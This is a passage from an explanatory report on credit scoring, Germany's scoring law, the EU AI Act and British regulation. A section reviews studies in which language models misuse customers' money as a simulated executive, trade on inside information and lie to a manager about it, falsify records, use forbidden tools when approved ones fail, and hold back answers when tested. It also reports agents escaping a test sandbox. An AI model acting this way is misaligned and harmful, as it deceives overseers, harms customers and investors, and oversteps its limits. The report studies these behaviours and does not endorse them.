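But Maria has two correct counterfactuals. The lender could also tell her that it would have approved her if she had not missed a payment, which is true but doesn't help her because she cannot undo it. A company that gives only one counterfactual can pick the least helpful or the least embarrassing. Acting on a counterfactual also doesn't guarantee approval. If she pays off the card with a new loan, a real model would probably count that loan against her, and the lender may have replaced the model by the time she applies again. A credit bureau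 can say what would have raised her score but may not know the bank's cutoff.

Neither method can show whether the inputs were correct or fair. If the missed payment belonged to a stranger with the same name, both would accurately explain a wrong decision. Maria would have to use her separate right under the GDPR to see the data and have it corrected. If the model included a proxy for ethnic origin, an explanation might list it under a harmless-sounding name. Statistical tests across many applicants, like those of Upstart's monitor, are better at finding such proxies.

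A lender would do best to give an individual applicant several counterfactuals she can act on, together with the data it used. Shapley values are more useful to a specialist who knows what comparison the lender chose.

### SCHUFA publishes its points

In March 2026 SCHUFA launched a score that needs neither method. According to SCHUFA, it runs from 100 to 999 points and has twelve criteria, each of which earns a number of points that anyone can add up. Fiedler (2026) writes in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* that people can calculate the score themselves. Because the points are simply added, their order does not matter, and a customer can see how many points she lost on each criterion. The score may be somewhat less accurate, since a simple sum can miss combinations like Maria's.

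Consumers and companies also now see the same score. Previously, according to BIIA, a trade association for the business information industry, the "basic score" SCHUFA gave consumers differed from the one it gave businesses. People who checked their score before applying for a loan therefore didn't see the one the lender would receive.

SCHUFA had refused to tell OQ its criteria and weights, calling them trade secrets. Eight years after her complaint, it advertises them, which suggests that secrecy mattered less to its business than it had claimed. Some information remains secret, since the points do not show how SCHUFA's statisticians chose them or how well the score predicts.

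The consumer federation collected complaints about the new score from March to May 2026. Its advisers record only striking cases, so the complaints do not show how common the problems are. One man wrote to SCHUFA in early April asking for information and a correction, and had received no reply a month later. Another had to pay for an official certificate to correct the record of how long he had lived at his address. These cases concern the rights to an explanation and to accurate data, which a transparent formula does not secure if SCHUFA does not answer requests.

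Other people understood the criteria and objected to them. They lost points for moving house or switching to a cheaper bank account. One asked what his flat had to do with his finances. A man with more than €300,000 in available money and no debts had a score of 695. SCHUFA could not have taken his savings into account because it does not record them. An explanation was not enough for these customers, who wanted SCHUFA to justify the criteria.

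### Germany's new law on scoring

On 17 April 2026 the German parliament replaced the section that the Wiesbaden court had doubted. The new section 37a of the data protection act, printed in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), the official law gazette, took effect on 20 November. It authorises scoring under Article 22 on several conditions. A score may not use a person's:

- age, sex or name;
- sensitive data such as health, religion or ethnic origin;
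- data from social networks;
- payments into and out of bank accounts;
- address.

The old law allowed a score to use address data as long as it used other data too. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), the report of the parliamentary committee that drafted the section, argued that this rule did too little against discrimination and was easy to get around. Bitkom (2026), the association of Germany's digital industry, had objected to a ban without exceptions and said that the draft did not provide legal certainty.

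The ban on using account payments is the opposite of the Kenyan regulator's approach, which favours payment records over contact lists. The German committee reasoned that payments reveal a great deal about how people live. The approaches differ partly because almost every German adult has a SCHUFA file, which gives a bureau other evidence, while a Kenyan trader may have none. But the ban also makes scores less likely to reflect the finances of people like the man with €300,000. Banks can still assess a borrower's income where other rules require it.

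A credit score that leaves out age can still include factors that depend on it. SCHUFA says that age, origin, sex and name do not count towards its score, according to Biallo (2026), a consumer finance publisher. Yet one of the criteria that people complained about is the age of their oldest credit card. A 22-year-old, who cannot have had a card for 15 years, told his local consumer advice centre that the score treated the normal circumstances of his age as risks. The length of a credit history can put a group at a disadvantage even if it is not a proxy for membership of that group, as with women in the Apple Card case.

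The law also requires scoring companies to disclose, on request, the data and criteria they used, the weights of those that influenced the score most, every score they produced and who received it. They must keep this information for a year. They must also explain how informative the score is, and the committee suggested using the Gini coefficient for this. It equals 2 × AUC − 1, where AUC is the measure used earlier, so an AUC of 0.75 becomes a Gini of 0.5. Few applicants will understand their score better from this number. The committee also suggested comparing the score with other people's, which is more likely to help them.

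Someone who disagrees with an automated decision can demand that a person decide. The committee expected about 20,000 challenges a year, assuming that 5% of 8 million requests for information would return an unfavourable result and that 5% of the people affected would object. It allowed 15 minutes for each challenge, including collecting the data and writing the reply. That is enough time for an employee to notice that a debt belongs to someone else, but hardly enough to reconsider whether a person with an unusual income is a good risk.

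The same statute also puts an EU directive on consumer credit into German law, and this part applies to lenders as well as bureaus. A lender that refuses a consumer loan because of a bureau's information must immediately tell the applicant about the refusal, which database it consulted and which kinds of data it considered. OQ had no such notice in 2018. If the lender used automated processing for an ordinary consumer loan, the applicant can also ask for a person to review the assessment and explain its logic and risks.

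### Proving that the score decided

People whom SCHUFA scored before the new law still had to show that the lender had relied on the score. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a man who received a table of every score SCHUFA had passed on about him in the previous twelve months. For enquiries by a single bank, the stated probability that he would pay ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, without explanation. He sued, and the higher regional court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose more.

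In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice set aside the Dresden judgments and sent four cases back for a new hearing, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). None of the four claimants has yet won a final judgment, but the judges made such claims easier to prove. Pfitzer, a lawyer, explains that applicants may only need to show that the refusal came soon after SCHUFA sent the score. This addresses a problem the EU ruling had left, since applicants know when a bank refused them but not how it decided.

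Under the new law, people who only want an explanation no longer seem to need to prove how much the lender relied on the score, because the duty to disclose applies to every company that produces such scores.

The number of credit scores based on wrong data is unknown. In May 2026 the German government told a member of parliament that it had no information on the extent of false entries. The Bundesregierung's *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (2026) adds that the government is funding a study of a fair and open scoring system, due to end this year. The study includes a comparison with European countries that run public scoring systems.

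### What the AI Act requires

Both court rulings help people who have already received a score. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties that companies must meet before they use a system. It treats AI systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk. Such systems affect access to money, housing and basic services, and they can repeat past discrimination. The high-risk category does not include systems that score companies.

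The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or uses it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses a system in its work. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both.

| Subject | Provider's duty | Deployer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine them for bias | Make sure that any input data it controls are relevant |
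| Documentation | Write a technical file and build in automatic logs | Keep the logs for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that a person can understand its limits and override it | Assign trained people with the authority to do so |
| Accuracy | Reach an appropriate level and state it in the instructions | Monitor the system in use and report serious problems |
| Effects on people | Manage known and foreseeable risks | Assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use |

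Providers of credit models generally assess their own compliance, without an outside auditor. To look for bias, they may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin if other data would not suffice and they meet strict conditions. The Act therefore distinguishes collecting such data for bias tests from using it to make credit decisions, much as Kelley and colleagues recommended for data on sex.

The Act leaves some doubt about who and what it covers. A bank that receives a score from a bureau does not run the system that produced it, so the bank may not be a deployer. OQ faced a similar problem. It is also uncertain whether a simple formula counts as AI. European Commission guidelines from February 2025 suggest that some uses of logistic regression do not, and a points table like SCHUFA's might not either. Such formulas can still disadvantage a group, as the logistic regression in Alcarva's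 tests did.

The Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud from the high-risk category for credit. These systems have to change quickly as criminals adapt. The German committee similarly left address checks against fraud in online shopping outside section 37a. But this kind of AI can freeze an honest person's money, as Bank of America's filter did. Someone whose bank blocks her account can still rely on Article 22 if the effect is significant, although the GDPR lets national laws authorise automated fraud checks.

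### Sixteen more months

The duties for credit scoring were to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The argument for the delay was that Europe's standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply. A phrase such as "sufficiently representative" does not tell a lender how much data it needs on which groups. Without a standard, each company would pay for its own interpretation and might have to redo the work later. The concern is realistic, because Upstart and its monitor could not agree on how much accuracy it was acceptable to lose for a fairer model, even though they shared far more information than most lenders and regulators do.

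Consumer and digital-rights groups opposed the postponement because it leaves people without protection that the EU had already promised them. Much of the Act also does not depend on technical standards. A bank can keep logs, or give an employee the authority to overrule the model, before the standards are finished. The delay also has a lasting effect, because the Act largely exempts systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. Any model that a lender introduces before December 2027 may therefore be exempt. This advantage should shrink over time, since lenders rebuild credit models fairly often.

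A shorter delay, limited to the duties that need standards, would have addressed most of the industry's concern with less harm to applicants. The rights to an explanation and to human review remain in force during the delay, but they mainly help people who know about them and ask. The postponed duties would require companies to look for bias even if nobody complained.

### The overlap with banking rules

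Banks already had to manage the risks of their models before the AI Act. In a chapter of *Automated Banks* (Bednarz and Zalnieriute, 2023), Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell described the European rules on AI in finance as a patchwork that lawyers had to piece together from data protection, consumer and banking law. The AI Act could have added more duplicate paperwork.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts common rules for EU banks, compared the Act with banking and payments law and reported in November 2025 that it found no significant contradictions. It considered the two complementary, expected banks to need some effort to combine them, and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. To reduce duplication, the Act lets banks meet some of its duties, such as those on quality management and monitoring, through the internal controls that banking law already requires. The authorities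 that supervise banks will generally also check their compliance with the Act.

The EBA's finding is good evidence that a bank can obey both sets of rules at once, but not that banking rules already protect applicants as well as the Act does. Banking rules mainly aim to keep banks sound and to stop people borrowing more than they can repay. A model that overestimates women's risk, like the one in Coots and colleagues' study, threatens neither aim. The EBA does tell banks, in its lending guidelines, to detect and prevent bias in automated credit decisions, but the Act makes that duty binding and extends it to companies that are not banks. Britain has no such Act and relies on its existing financial rules instead.

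## Language models tested as loan officers, executives and traders

A credit bureau's scoring system only turns a person's data into a number, but a language model can read a whole loan file, recommend a decision and, as an agent, carry it out. Language models were not built specifically to lend or trade. In 2023 and 2024, three groups of researchers gave them simulated jobs in finance to see whether they would discriminate, misuse customers' money, or break the law and hide it. AI companies have since released much stronger models, so these experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Other researchers have run similar tests on newer models, with mixed results.

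### One mortgage application in six versions

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Stein and colleagues took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, listing the applicant as Black or white with a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. The income, loan and home stayed the same. They gave each version to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and asked whether to approve the loan and which of 15 interest rates, from 3% to 10%, to offer.

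For Black applicants, GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often and interest rates 0.35 points higher than for otherwise identical white applicants. The gaps were wider for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, they were 13.3 points for approvals and 0.47 points for interest rates. On an average loan of $334,000, that rate difference adds about $35,700 in interest over 30 years.

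A credit score 61 points higher raised approvals by 4.3 percentage points. Being listed as Black therefore lowered an applicant's chance of approval about as much as a credit score 120 points lower (8.5 ÷ 4.3 × 61). Its effect on the interest rate was equivalent to about 30 points. The paper's introduction gives 52 and 22 points instead, so these equivalents are rough.

Bowen and colleagues then told the model to "use no bias" in each decision. That closed the approval gap and cut the interest-rate gap by 60%. In conference slides, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) also showed how much the gaps shrank when the application only hinted at race.

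| How the application signalled race | Gap in approvals | Gap in interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 8.5 points | 0.35 points |
| Stated outright, with "use no bias" | None | 0.14 points |
| A name that most people perceive as Black or white | 1.3 points | 0.10 points |
| A city with a high or low share of Black residents | Too small to distinguish from chance | 0.06 points |

The lower half of the table is closer to real lending, because US mortgage lenders are not allowed to use an applicant's race but do know the applicant's name and address. A gap of 1.3 points would still mean 13 fewer approvals for every 1,000 Black applicants.

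The researchers also checked whether the model was responding to real differences in risk. In a sample of 1,000 real loans, Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments about equally often. This evidence is weak because the margin of error was about eight points either way and fewer than 10% of all borrowers fell behind. The model's own answers are more convincing evidence. After allowing for credit quality, the rates it offered Black borrowers were 0.43 points higher than those it offered white borrowers when the researchers disclosed race, and almost the same when they withheld it.

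Seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta showed similar patterns. Bowen and colleagues chose mortgage approval because the law regulates it strictly, so a model that discriminates there may well do so elsewhere. They did not expect lenders to use an off-the-shelf chatbot for the task.

### Newer loan tests disagree

Cook, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, and Kazinnik of Stanford doubted that an instruction could remove the bias. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), they tested five models from 2024 that anyone can download. One prompt described a Black or a white man who wanted a loan and gave only his credit score. A model from the French company Mistral offered Black men with poor scores higher interest rates, but it was also more confident about approving them. Across the models, minority applicants did worse on average.

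Cook and Kazinnik changed the model's internal calculations instead of its prompt. They used a control vector, a list of numbers added to the model's intermediate results to push them away from a concept, in this case race. This reduced the gap in loan terms between Black and white applicants by a third on average, and by 70% in the most biased cases.

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, found further evidence against relying on instructions. They took loan applications that real lenders had refused in five US states and made a second version of each, changing only the neighbourhood details. The original area was one where a minority group was concentrated, and the replacement was a mostly white area of similar income in the same city. They gave each of the 8,373 pairs to four small models under four different prompts.

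Three of the four models refused the same loan applications more often when they came from minority areas. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap, refusing 54.7% of applications from mostly Hispanic areas of New York state and 34.0% of the same applications when they came from white areas. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably reduce the gap, and under some prompts it grew.

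When a model refused both versions, it usually gave more reasons for the refusal in the minority area. Anti-bias prompts widened the gap in how often the models gave the reason "other". US law requires lenders to give specific reasons, and an applicant told "other" does not know what to fix before applying again.

Other recent tests found no gap, or a gap in the opposite direction. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. Across their 36 planned comparisons, chance alone would produce about two apparently significant gaps at the usual 5% threshold, so they set a stricter one, and no gap met it. They also planted gaps of known size to test their method, which detected them.

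*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for factors that affect a model's decisions but never appear in its stated reasoning. In the loan test, QwQ-32B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 favoured minority applicants, and five models favoured women. Every racial effect the study detected across its three tasks favoured the minority group. A lender that used these models would also be committing disparate treatment, against white applicants and men.

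The way a test signals race probably explains much of the disagreement. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann found no gap in decisions on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed in the applicant's name. They report the same main findings for Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the largest gaps in Agarwal's audit. But Agarwal and colleagues gave the model the percentage of minority residents in the area, a much stronger signal than a name. They also used only applications that lenders had refused. Many of these were presumably borderline, so a small influence could change the model's decision.

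Tripathy and Buckmann then examined the models' internal signals. The difference between the signals for Black and white names grew as each model processed the application, even though it did not affect the decision. When the researchers amplified this difference and added it back at a sensitive point, they changed nearly all the decisions they were trying to change. This somewhat overstates the danger, because they multiplied the difference by up to 40, far beyond what any real name would produce. They could also make a model consistently biased by training fewer than 6,000 added parameters, which is a more practical concern. A bank that tests a model and later adapts it to its own documents should therefore test it again.

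### An executive with other people's money

*Chat Bankman-Fried* (Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment based on the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, went to prison for misusing customers' deposits. The five researchers, who work at the Bank of Italy but were expressing their own views, asked twelve models to play the chief executive of a firm that holds customers' money and may use it only to carry out their orders. The firm's trading division cannot repay a loan due the next day, and the firm will close if the division defaults. The division's head asks for customers' money to make a few more trades and promises to return it by evening. The model can refuse, hand over half, or hand over everything.

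The researchers ran the basic scenario 500 times with each model and counted any payment as misconduct. OpenAI's o1-preview misused customers' money in 10% of runs, GPT-4 Turbo in 41% and GPT-4o mini in 47%. The other nine models did so in at least 75% of runs, including GPT-4o, which did so in nearly every run. The models often treated this as another business risk to weigh against possible profit. Only o1-preview consistently applied the idea that the firm owed its customers a duty.

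To see which incentives mattered, the researchers varied seven features of the story, such as the size of the loan and the executive's attitude to risk. Each feature had three settings, and they ran all 2,187 combinations 25 times on each model. They used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed the chance of misconduct.

The formula adds up effects on the log-odds scale, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so the same incentive can have very different results depending on how often a model already misuses the money. Suppose, for illustration, that making the executive cautious lowers the log-odds by 2. A model that misuses the money 47% of the time would then do so about 11% of the time, but one that misuses it 98% of the time would still do so about 87% of the time.

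Most models misused the money less often when the executive was cautious, the expected profit was low, the loan was large, the trading division seemed unreliable, or the industry was regulated. Caution and expected profit usually had the strongest effects. Telling the executive that internal auditors might check the firm reduced misuse only in o1-preview, and it increased misuse in o3-mini. If a bank puts an audit warning in an agent's instructions, the warning may not work as it would on an employee.

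Some of the agreement with economic theory comes from the design, because the researchers adjusted the wording on GPT-4o mini until its answers moved as theory predicted. The other eleven models mostly responded in the same direction without such adjustment, which is better evidence of agreement. The forced choice is a more serious limit, because a real executive could call a lawyer, ask the lender for another week or tell the regulator. The misconduct rates can therefore be used to compare models under identical conditions, but not to predict how often a real system would take customers' money.

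*Loyalty Capture* (November 2026) tested newer models as advisers on a company's spending, in a scenario where the chief executive's bonus depended on a profit target. When the bonus was at risk, five models from five laboratories shifted their advice towards cutting investment if they reported to the chief executive. Some explicitly calculated the effect on the bonus. Nobody in the scenario asked for anything illegal, and the shift would be hard to spot in a single recommendation.

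Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, tested seven open models from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8 Max. In one task, the models filled in records such as tax reports and medical claims from a fixed set of facts. Without any prompting to distort the facts, the models falsified or omitted some in 1.2% of cases. When the prompt implied that the organisation preferred a different account, the rate rose to 24.8%. Raising the stakes had no consistent effect.

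These models seem to respond more to apparent permission than to financial pressure. Biancotti's scenario contained both, because a senior colleague was asking for the money. For a bank, what the agent reads matters because a careless internal memo or a message planted by a fraudster could supply that permission.

### A trader with inside information

The best-known of the three experiments appears in *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023), by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. They gave GPT-4 the role of a trader at an investment firm under pressure to perform. Its manager had made clear that the firm did not allow insider trading. When GPT-4 received a tip about a merger that was not yet public, it often bought the shares anyway and then gave the manager a different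 reason for the trade, although nobody had told it to lie.

The result depends heavily on the wording. A member of the Bank of Italy team wrote, in a post also titled *Chat Bankman-Fried*, that attempts to reproduce the insider trade had failed before one succeeded. In the published experiment, how often GPT-4 made the trade changed with the strength of the warnings.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, rebuilt the scenario with two 2026 models, Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. A language model scores each possible answer and then usually picks one at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely, so a single lie can occur by chance. Shkolnikov measured the scores the models gave to possible answers when they were asked whether they had received inside information.

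He varied whether the manager already knew about the tip. When she did not know, so that a lie could work, Gemma's preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points higher and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The effect depended on how he phrased the question. For Gemma, it was 59 points with a positively worded question and 8 points with a negatively worded one.

Shkolnikov also tested where the strategy came from. Giving the models a motive to hide the tip had much less effect than also telling them how, which raised concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. He concludes that such experiments cannot show that a model has a deceptive goal of its own, because the prompt supplies the role and the motive, and the training data may supply the rest.

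If the deception comes mainly from the instructions, a firm can reduce it by changing them, but a goal inside the model would remain under new instructions. The source of the deception makes no difference to the manager who receives a false report or to the investors on the other side of the trade. Shkolnikov agrees that the behaviour can be harmful either way.

In at least one trading simulation, the models were rarely dishonest. Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026), in *Language–Action Decoupling*, used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to simulate a firm with two traders, a manager and a founder who could threaten to take capital away. The manager saw only what the traders reported. When the manager used those reports to divide the capital, so that a lie might benefit the traders, they misreported their positions in 4 of 1,200 decisions. When a lie could gain them nothing, they did so in 23.

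The manager's behaviour is more relevant to supervision. Once the founder attached consequences to poor results, the average gap between the two traders' capital grew from 0.55 to 0.85, out of a total of 2. But explicit threats to cut capital appeared in only 0.3% of the manager's messages, so a compliance officer who read only the messages could have missed the change. The experiment tested only one model, and the effect was much weaker without one of the five pressure levels.

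### What a simulated test can show

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models nearly always recognised an undisguised audit. An application that lists the applicant's race and asks for a one-line verdict is an obvious example. If a newer model passes a test like Bowen's, the result is therefore weaker evidence of how it would treat real applicants than a pass by GPT-4 Turbo would have been.

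A model may recognise a test without changing its answers. Qi and colleagues measured the effect by telling models that they were under evaluation, which tended to make them falsify records and use forbidden tools slightly less often. In a third task, the models had to answer every question as well as they could, and the warning tended to make them do slightly worse on questions about hazardous science than on harmless ones. Holding back answers was the misconduct in that task, so a warning does not always make a model behave better. Simulations can also exaggerate misconduct, because a model may treat the scenario as fiction and play the villain that the story seems to call for.

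Results also depend on how the question is posed. In Vohra and Ravikiran's side-by-side comparisons, being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic trait did. A bank therefore learns most by testing the exact system it plans to use, with its own prompts and documents presented as ordinary work, and by repeating the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

Even a perfect test result does not rule out rare failures. If an agent makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. For 500 trials, the number that Biancotti and colleagues used for each model, that limit is 0.6%. An agent with that error rate that makes a million payments a year would get 6,000 of them wrong. Simulations are good at showing that a failure is possible and what triggers it, but to learn how often it happens, a bank needs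 records of what its agents do in real use.

A test can also cause real damage. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Shkolnikov points out that the evaluation supplied the goal and the surrounding software kept the agents running until they reached a stopping point, so he sees the incident as evidence of capability and poor control, not malice. A bank that tests an agent on live accounts runs the same kind of risk.

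### What firms let agents do

Banks give language models far less authority than these experiments did. Cook and Kazinnik acknowledge that lenders do not normally let language models decide on loans, and Tripathy and Buckmann note that specialised credit models usually predict default better from tables of figures. Language models are more useful for extracting information from documents, which a credit model can use. Even so, a language model that summarises an applicant's file unfavourably can affect the lending decision.

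Agarwal and colleagues report that 38% of US mortgage lenders used AI in 2024, and that Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae have since required lenders to document and oversee their AI systems. In Britain, the regulators' 2026 survey showed that hardly any firms let AI agents act largely on their own.

Card networks were already preparing for AI shopping agents in April 2025, when Visa and Mastercard each announced a system that lets an agent pay with a token instead of the card number. The network can tie the token to one agent and to limits the customer sets. That September, Google published a payment protocol in which the customer digitally signs a "mandate" recording what the agent may buy.

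Such limits cap the damage from a mistake and leave evidence of what the customer approved. Suppose a customer authorises an agent to buy running shoes for up to $100. If it buys a $300 coat, the network can block the payment, or she can use the mandate to prove the error. But if it buys the right shoes in the wrong size, the payment is within the limits and the mandate does not help her.

An agent may also try another route when the approved one fails. In simulated scientific and cybersecurity tasks, Qi and colleagues gave models an approved tool and a risky one that the instructions warned against. In 18 of 21 comparisons, the models used the risky tool more often when the approved one had failed permanently than when it was only delayed. A payment agent can face the same choice when a bank rejects a transfer. Removing the agent's access to a forbidden route is safer than warning against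 it.

### Who pays when an agent gets it wrong

When a financial firm's own trading software fails, the firm bears the loss. In August 2012, faulty software at the US brokerage Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the company more than $460 million. The SEC fined it a further $12 million for inadequate controls. The software followed fixed rules, but the firm would have borne the loss whatever kind of software it used.

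EU rules require investment firms to test trading algorithms before use, monitor them in real time and keep records, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, holds firms fully responsible even for algorithms they buy from others.

The United States has less specific guidance. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency replaced their main guidance on managing model risk, and the new version excludes generative AI and agents because they are new and changing quickly. Banks remain responsible for the agents they run, but this guidance does not cover how to check them.

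Agents are also harder to check than older trading programs. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes how an agent's stored memory can shape later orders, and how someone could corrupt that memory without triggering the usual risk controls. A supplier may update the underlying model after the firm has tested it, leaving the firm liable for a version it has never examined.

Firms are also responsible for what their software tells customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

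The law is less clear when the agent works for the customer. US rules on electronic payments limit what a customer can lose through an unauthorised transfer from her bank account. This protection generally doesn't cover transfers made by a person to whom she gave the means of access, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. It isn't obvious how a rule about persons applies to software. In the EU and Britain, whether a payment is authorised depends mainly on whether the customer consented to it in the way she had agreed with her bank. If she gave the agent her credentials or a spending limit, a payment within that limit will probably count as authorised, even if the agent bought the wrong thing.

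She could then ask the shop for a refund or claim against the company that supplied the agent, though its terms may exclude such losses. Payment firms could settle most of these cases in advance by promising to refund losses from an agent's mistakes up to a fixed amount. A refund guarantee was also the most popular condition for trusting an AI assistant in the FIS survey.

Misconduct raises a different problem, because some offences depend on what a person knew. US insider trading law generally requires proof that someone knowingly or recklessly used inside information. If an agent traded on a confidential document it found in the firm's files and no employee noticed, prosecutors might struggle to show that anyone had the necessary knowledge. But the SEC could still penalise a brokerage for giving the agent access to the document, because US law requires brokerages to maintain and enforce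 written policies against the misuse of inside information.

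## Britain and Singapore: supervising AI through existing duties and guidelines

While the EU wrote a law for AI, Britain and Singapore left AI in finance to their existing supervisors. Britain's regulators apply firms' existing general duties to AI and publish examples of how to meet them. Singapore's central bank has written guidelines specific to AI, which firms must put into practice by 2027 and 2028.

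### The duties British firms already have

In June 2026 an FCA official wrote that "we are not going to introduce new regulations for AI", according to the trade publication FOW (2026). The regulator relies mainly on two existing sets of rules.

Britain's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) looks for suitable products, fair value, clear communication and accessible support, according to *UK FCA clarifies expectations on the consumer duty*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman.

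The second is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes named executives answerable for parts of a firm. A regulator can fine or ban an executive if the firm breaks a rule in her area and the regulator shows that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that failed, and many could not use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they fined its former chief information officer £81,620 because he had not made sure that the supplier running the system was ready. The system was not AI, but a manager who accepts an AI supplier's assurances without checking them runs the same risk.

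Large banks also have to follow model risk principles that the Bank of England's supervisory arm issued in 2023. They must list their models, rank them by importance, have each one checked by people who did not build it, and monitor it in use. The principles apply to any kind of model, from a spreadsheet to a neural network. But they cover only banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements, so they do not apply to most fintech lenders.

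### One faulty tool under each duty

Suppose a bank uses an AI tool to screen online credit card applications for fraud. The tool has learned that fraudsters often pause, go back and restart the form, so it refuses people who do. Applicants with dementia, poor eyesight or a recent bereavement do the same. Of 10,000 applicants, 1,000 are in one of these situations, and the tool refuses 20% of them and 8% of the others. The overall refusal rate is 9.2%, and a manager who sees only that figure has little reason to worry.

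The Consumer Duty does not oblige a bank to lend to anyone, so the refusals alone would not breach it. But these refusals have nothing to do with whether the applicants can repay, and the bank could have foreseen them. The bank must also monitor whether some groups of customers fare worse than others, so it should have found the 20%. The FCA could fine the bank and make it compensate people.

To find the 20%, the bank must know who is vulnerable. Linklaters' *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service* reports that the regulator praised the use of an AI tool that checks call recordings for customers who mention a possible vulnerability. Such a tool would not help here, because someone refused through a web form may never call.

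Under the senior managers' rules, the FCA would ask what the responsible executive did before and after the launch. If she never asked for refusal rates by group, she would struggle to defend herself. If she asked and her staff gave her a plausible but wrong answer, she probably took reasonable steps. It is much less clear how well she has to understand the model.

The model risk principles might not expose the problem. The people checking the tool would test whether it catches fraud, and it might well pass. It refuses 120 more vulnerable applicants than it would at the ordinary 8% rate, but this costs the bank almost nothing, so checkers who think mainly about the bank's losses have little reason to look at who those applicants are.

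A disabled applicant also has rights outside the financial rules. The Equality Act 2010 bans neutral practices that put disabled people at a particular disadvantage, unless the firm can justify them. This ban resembles the effects test that US regulators removed from their credit rules, and it covers credit cards as well as mortgages. She could sue the bank under the Act, but she would need evidence about other applicants that only the bank holds. She cannot sue under the Consumer Duty, because the FCA decided in 2022 not to give customers that right, despite requests from consumer groups. She can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free.

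### MPs accuse the regulators of waiting

The Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, opened an inquiry into AI in finance in February 2025. Its *Oral evidence* (2025) records that the first witnesses, who appeared in May, came from the trade bodies for banks, insurers and financial markets. The MPs heard that lenders and insurers might not explain AI decisions, that firms might tailor products so finely that the poorest people are left with none, and that AI search tools might give misleading financial advice.

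Their report came out on 20 January 2026. According to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026), they concluded that the FCA and the Bank of England were not doing enough to stop AI from harming consumers or destabilising markets, and urged them to give up their "wait and see" approach. They made three main recommendations:

- Before 2026 was out, the FCA should give firms practical guidance on applying consumer protection rules to AI, and on how well senior managers must understand the systems in their charge.
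- The FCA and the Bank should run stress tests specific to AI, to prepare firms for market shocks that automated systems set off.
- The Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, which would put them under direct supervision.

The MPs accepted that the duties exist but complained that firms could not tell what the duties required. The MPs did not ask for an AI law here.

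Their strongest evidence of delay was that the Treasury had not designated any supplier as a critical third party more than a year after the regulators published the rules for such companies in November 2024. In October 2025, a failure at Amazon's cloud service had disrupted several British banks. The charge of delay is less fair to the Bank of England, which had consulted on AI in 2022 and issued its model risk principles in 2023.

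### How the authorities replied

FIN's *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026) reports that all three authorities rejected the "wait and see" criticism. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) summarises their replies, which the committee published on 16 April. The Treasury said existing rules require firms to manage the risks of technology, including AI. The FCA pointed to its 2024 explanation of how its rules apply to AI, and to a "sandbox" where firms can test AI systems with real-world data and borrowed computing power. The FCA also welcomed the government's plan to bring AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act, Britain's law on harmful online content.

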